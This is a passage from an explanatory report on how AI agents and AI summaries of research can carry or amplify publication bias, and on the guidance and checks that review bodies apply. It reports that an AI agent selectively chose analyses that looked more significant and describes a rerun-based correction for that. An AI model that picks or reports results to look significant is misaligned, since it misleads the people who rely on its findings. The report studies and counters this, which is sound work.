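AI could also reduce bias by checking papers after publication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reports that agents can reproduce a large share of published results from the original data and code. But a p-hacked result can pass this check, because rerunning the reported analysis gives the reported number.

Gunsilius and colleagues have a better test for results that came from an agent. Unlike a person, an agent can start again with no memory of its first attempt. They reran GPT-6 Luna on random tenths of each dataset and recorded whether it chose the same analysis. When that analysis looked at least as significant as it had originally, Luna chose it 10.1% of the time. Otherwise, it did so only 0.3% of the time. With a and b for these two rates, the correction is:

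corrected p = (p × a) ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

At those rates, a reported p-value of 0.01 becomes 0.25. Across the simulated trials, the full procedure cut the false positive rate from 98% to 5.1%.

The correction also misses some real effects. When the researchers made the programme raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance detected the effect in 79% of datasets, but the corrected test did so in only half. The procedure takes hundreds of agent runs per finding, and it can't account for someone rewriting the prompt after seeing a disappointing answer.

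It also requires the original agent, prompt and data, which a reader of the finished paper may not have. In Luo and colleagues' study, a model audited AI-written papers for problems such as selective reporting. When given only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When also given the system's logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code for AI-generated research. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (2026) describes a way to record everything an agent tries and then test the result on data the agent has not used.

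## When a decision can rest on an AI summary of research

Whether a biased summary does harm depends on the decision someone uses it to make. An estimate that is 60% too high can still lead to the right choice in one decision, while a smaller error can lead to the wrong choice in another.

### How bias changes a choice

Suppose the treatment in the running example is a school programme, and an education ministry values each 0.01 standard deviations of improvement at $1 million a year. At a cost of $25 million a year, the programme is worth funding only if its effect exceeds 0.25 standard deviations. At $10 million, the threshold is 0.10. The table shows the yearly net benefit the ministry would calculate from each estimate. The skewed search picks significant papers at twice the rate of non-significant ones.

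| Estimate | Programme costs $25 million | Programme costs $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| True effect, 0.20 | $5 million loss | $10 million gain |
| Published average, 0.32 | $7 million gain | $22 million gain |
| Skewed search, 0.38 | $13 million gain | $28 million gain |

At the higher cost, the ministry would fund a programme that loses money if it relied on either biased estimate. At the lower cost, all three estimates support funding, and the only harm from the bias is that the ministry expects too much of the programme.

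The search's extra bias changes neither choice, because the published average already gives the wrong answer at a threshold of 0.25. The extra bias would matter only for a threshold between 0.32 and 0.38, which the skewed search's estimate exceeds but the published average doesn't. In this example, inherited bias affects more choices than amplification does, since it leads to the wrong answer for any threshold between 0.20 and 0.32.

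Even with a wide margin, the ministry can make the wrong choice if it can afford only one of two programmes. Suppose the other programme also costs $10 million and has a true effect of 0.25, and its published average is also 0.25 because researchers published every study. Both programmes easily pass the threshold of 0.10, but the ministry would choose the one with the published average of 0.32 and give up $5 million a year.

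The ministry doesn't know the true effect, but it can work out how far the estimate would have to fall to change the decision. The estimate of 0.32 would have to fall by 22% to reach 0.25 and by 69% to reach 0.10. For the 12 older antidepressants, the FDA's estimate was 24% below the journals' estimate. In the 15 psychology comparisons, effects in the published meta-analyses were on average almost three times as large as in the replications. Reductions of these sizes would take 0.32 to about 0.24 and 0.11. Neither is a valid correction for a different literature, but both results would support funding if the threshold were 0.10 and not if it were 0.25.

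The ministry also needs less certainty if it can reverse its decision. It could first test the programme on 1,600 pupils, half of them in a control group, which would give a standard error of about 0.05. If the true effect were 0.20, the trial's estimate would exceed 0.25 only 16% of the time. The ministry would then be using the summary only to decide whether to pay for a trial. There is no such safeguard when a hospital closes a service and its staff leave, or when a patient has an irreversible operation. But someone choosing which papers to read first can use even a quite biased summary, because reading the papers may correct the bias.

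### What review organizations require

The main guidance on AI in reviews comes from RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), an initiative started by people from Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration and an international group on review automation. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, RAISE began with a survey that drew 164 responses, and it published its first recommendations in September 2024. It now has separate papers on good practice, on building and evaluating tools, and on choosing and using them.

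In November 2025, four organizations that publish reviews, Cochrane, Campbell, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, set out a joint position on AI. Under the *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), review authors remain accountable for the whole review, including the decision to use AI. They must disclose any AI that makes or suggests a judgement, such as which studies to include, how reliable a study is or how strong the evidence is overall. They must state the tool's name, version and date of use, its purpose and limitations, and any interest they have in it. They generally don't need to mention AI that only corrects spelling or grammar.

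Authors must also show that the tool won't undermine the review's conclusions. They can cite published evaluations, preferably including independent ones, but if those cover a different kind of topic, they may need to test the tool on their own review first. Flemyng and colleagues also tell authors to consider who will use the review, for what purpose, and how much error is acceptable for that purpose. This is similar to the ministry's calculation but has no numerical threshold.

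In *Right tool, right job*, Flemyng gives reasons to reject a tool, such as performance claims that rest only on the developer's own studies, or validation that nobody can replicate. RAISE currently recommends that reviewers use tools based on language models only if they take the extra precaution of checking the output by hand or validating the tool within their review. Thomas and Hair say that checking by hand suits tasks such as drafting text, whereas screening studies and extracting data call for validation.

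The guidance is stricter about combining results. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* lists language models as "not acceptable" for quantitative synthesis across studies. The company, which sells review software, stresses that this is its own reading of RAISE. The rule would still allow a language model to extract the numbers if a person checks them and ordinary statistical software pools them.

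Agencies that assess treatments for public health systems take a similar position. NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, said in 2024 that companies should use AI in their submissions only where it adds demonstrable value, and should keep a capable, informed person involved. Canada's Drug Agency also stresses transparency and rigour, and advises using AI only when it is appropriate and valuable, according to *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*.

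All of this applies to people who produce reviews or submit evidence, and it places no duty on an official who asks a chatbot whether a programme works.

### How the guidance treats publication bias

Flemyng and colleagues warn that misusing AI could make existing biases worse, but their statement never mentions publication bias. They give the example of tools trained or tested only on English-language or open-access papers.

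The statement does address publication bias indirectly. It requires authors to disclose AI use in GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence in which suspected publication bias is one reason to lower a rating. It also tells authors to follow reporting standards such as PRISMA, a checklist that includes how reviewers assessed the risk of missing results. A Cochrane author who follows these rules should therefore consider publication bias, but the statement doesn't tell them to check whether the AI tool made it worse.

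Cochrane's own trial of AI tools has the same gap. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) describes the trial, CESAR, which compares several tools with a shared control group and can drop or add tools as it runs. It will cover roughly 15 updates of Cochrane reviews. According to Flemyng, CESAR will drop a screening tool if it finds less than 80% of the relevant studies, or if the 95% confidence interval for that share lies entirely below 95%. It will drop a data extraction tool if more than 3% of the data contain major errors, with a target of 2%.

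These limits are useful, but they apply to null and significant studies together. A tool that found 80% of the 34 published studies in the example would miss about seven. If it missed them at random, the average would stay near 0.32. If all seven had null results, the average would rise to 0.37. The estimate would then be off by 0.17 instead of 0.12, a bias ratio of about 1.4. CESAR's teams will know what each missed study found, so they could report separate rates for null and significant studies with little extra work.

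*ARISMA* (2026), a newer proposal for guidelines on AI-assisted reviews, cites evidence that models' summaries make broader claims than the original studies support. Such guidelines could help authors avoid overstating published results, but they wouldn't recover unpublished ones.

### A review in 20 hours

The main attraction of these tools is speed. Times Higher Education's *AI could speed up literature reviews from ‘weeks to hours’* (3 December 2026) reported that AI could make reviews nearly 20 times faster, but that they would still need human oversight. The figure comes from *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews*, the study of infectious disease reviews described earlier, and is based on 20 hours of computing versus an estimated 385 hours of human work.

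*AgentSLR* (2026), a workshop version of the study, reports a 58-fold speed-up. The larger figure compares 48 eight-hour working days with less than one day of continuous computing. Neither figure includes the time people would need to check the results, which the researchers leave to future work.

The two versions also give different impressions of how well the system performs. The workshop abstract calls it "comparable to human researchers", while the longer paper concludes that the models are not yet reliable enough to use without supervision. An assistant that read only the workshop abstract could reasonably tell a ministry that AI matches experts at this work.

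The longer paper recommends using AI mainly to speed up human-led reviews, especially for reading full texts after people have screened the abstracts. Reviewers can remove a study that the AI wrongly included, but they may never learn of one that it wrongly excluded.

### Whether people check the output

All of these recommendations depend on people checking what the AI produces, and there is little evidence on how well they do it. *Artificial Intelligence Tools for Automating Evidence Synthesis* (Harasgama, 2026) found 222 studies of AI review tools, from 2021 to early 2025. Most measured technical performance. Only one was a randomized trial, and few tested a tool in a real review.

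In a small interview-style study listed in AI Search Evidence Wiki, an index of research on these tools, researchers verified sources because the tools' answers sounded confident but didn't make clear where their claims came from. Researchers may check more than other users would, because they know how to read a paper and often have access to it.

Other professionals stop using tools they can't judge. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, guidelines or health technology assessments. Of these, 89% had used an automation tool, but they often stopped using one. The biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

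More accurate tools won't necessarily solve this. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), which tests a review system with compulsory human checkpoints, cites a finding by Bansal and colleagues that a more accurate AI doesn't automatically improve how well a person and the AI perform together. One plausible reason is that people check less carefully when errors are rare. The paper also cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues in which designs that made people think before accepting an AI's answer reduced over-reliance. But people rated these designs less favourably than easier ones, so a company competing for users has a reason to leave them out.

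A person's agreement with an AI's decision is also weaker evidence that the decision was right if they saw it before making their own, because they may be inclined to agree with it. *Observing the Conduct of Systematic Reviews with Generative AI Support* (2026) describes a graduate software engineering course that planned for students to do each stage of a review by hand and then with AI. Every group screened studies both ways, but some used the AI first.

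Even careful checking can miss publication bias. A person who compares every sentence in a summary with its source will catch misquotations and exaggerated claims but won't learn anything about studies the summary doesn't cite.

### What people would do instead

A full systematic review is seldom the realistic alternative to an AI summary. Harasgama cites an estimate that the average review takes about 67 weeks. If the ministry's programme costs $10 million a year, waiting that long would forgo almost $13 million in net benefit, and the review would only confirm the right choice. If it costs $25 million, the wait would avoid a loss of about $6 million, but only if the reviewers corrected for publication bias. If they only pooled the published papers, they would report 0.32, and the ministry would fund the programme anyway.

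Human reviewers also make mistakes. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 15% of the data items extracted for systematic reviews contain errors, though most are minor. Often only one person screens the abstracts in a rapid review, and Flemyng and colleagues put the risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study at 13%. They suggest that an AI tool could act as a second screener. Cochrane acknowledges that there is no agreement on how accurate an AI-assisted review needs to be, and that people are rarely 100% accurate.

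A UK government study, *AI assisted vs human only evidence review*, compared two rapid reviews of how new technology affects growth and productivity. AI sped up the analysis and synthesis, but its first draft was stilted and needed more revision. The finished reviews were similar in quality. Each cited about 20 studies, though not all the same ones. Each identified six mechanisms and drew three conclusions, and four of the mechanisms and two of the conclusions were similar. This was a single case study, and two human teams might have differed just as much, so the differences don't show what AI added or missed.

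Sometimes the alternative to an AI summary is no review at all, and an official relies on the one study everybody remembers. In the running example, the significant papers average 0.50, so an official who remembered a typical one would expect an effect two and a half times the true size. An AI summary that covered all 34 published papers and reported 0.32 would be a clear improvement, even though its bias ratio is 1. But easy access to summaries can also make decisions worse if a ministry settles for one when it would once have commissioned a proper review with a search for unpublished trials.

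### Checks on an AI summary

Advice on using AI for research often focuses on invented references. Dementia Researcher's *Using AI for a Literature Review, Without Fake References* (2026), for example, recommends tools that link to real papers. This is a sensible first check, but a summary can cite 34 real papers accurately and still overstate the effect by 60%. The table lists checks for other failures.

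| Check | Failure it could catch |
|---|---|
| Open the most important papers and compare their main results and confidence intervals with the summary | Misread numbers, or spin copied from an abstract |
| Compare the people, dose and duration studied with the summary's wording | A claim broader than the evidence |
| Ask for every relevant study, then look for a null result you already know about | A search or selection that favours famous or positive papers |
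| See whether several citations lead back to the same trial or dataset | Repetition that looks like independent support |
| Look up the main papers' retraction status | Results that a journal has withdrawn |
| Compare each main outcome with the trial's registry entry | Outcome switching |
| Ask for each study's estimate and standard error | A verdict based on counting significant papers |
| Search a registry for finished trials that the summary doesn't mention | Missing studies |

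Library access may improve the search more than a second tool would. In Al Kalbani and colleagues' test, five tools together found 57 of the 102 relevant articles in their first searches, while Codex alone found 82 once it had a university login.

The table of estimates and standard errors also allows a simple test for missing null results. If the effect in the example were 0.32 and no studies were missing, each study would have a 36% chance of a significant result. About 12 of the 34 papers should then be significant, but 17 are. Chance alone would produce at least 17 about 6% of the time, so the excess suggests that null results are missing but doesn't prove it. A reader who finds such an excess can ask for a corrected estimate, preferably from several methods, since they often disagree.

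A registry search gives more direct evidence in fields where researchers register their studies. If the ministry found 100 finished trials and the summary cited 34, it would know that up to two-thirds of the results might be missing, but not what the missing trials had found. At a cost of $10 million it could reasonably go ahead, but at $25 million it should look for the missing results or run its own trial first.
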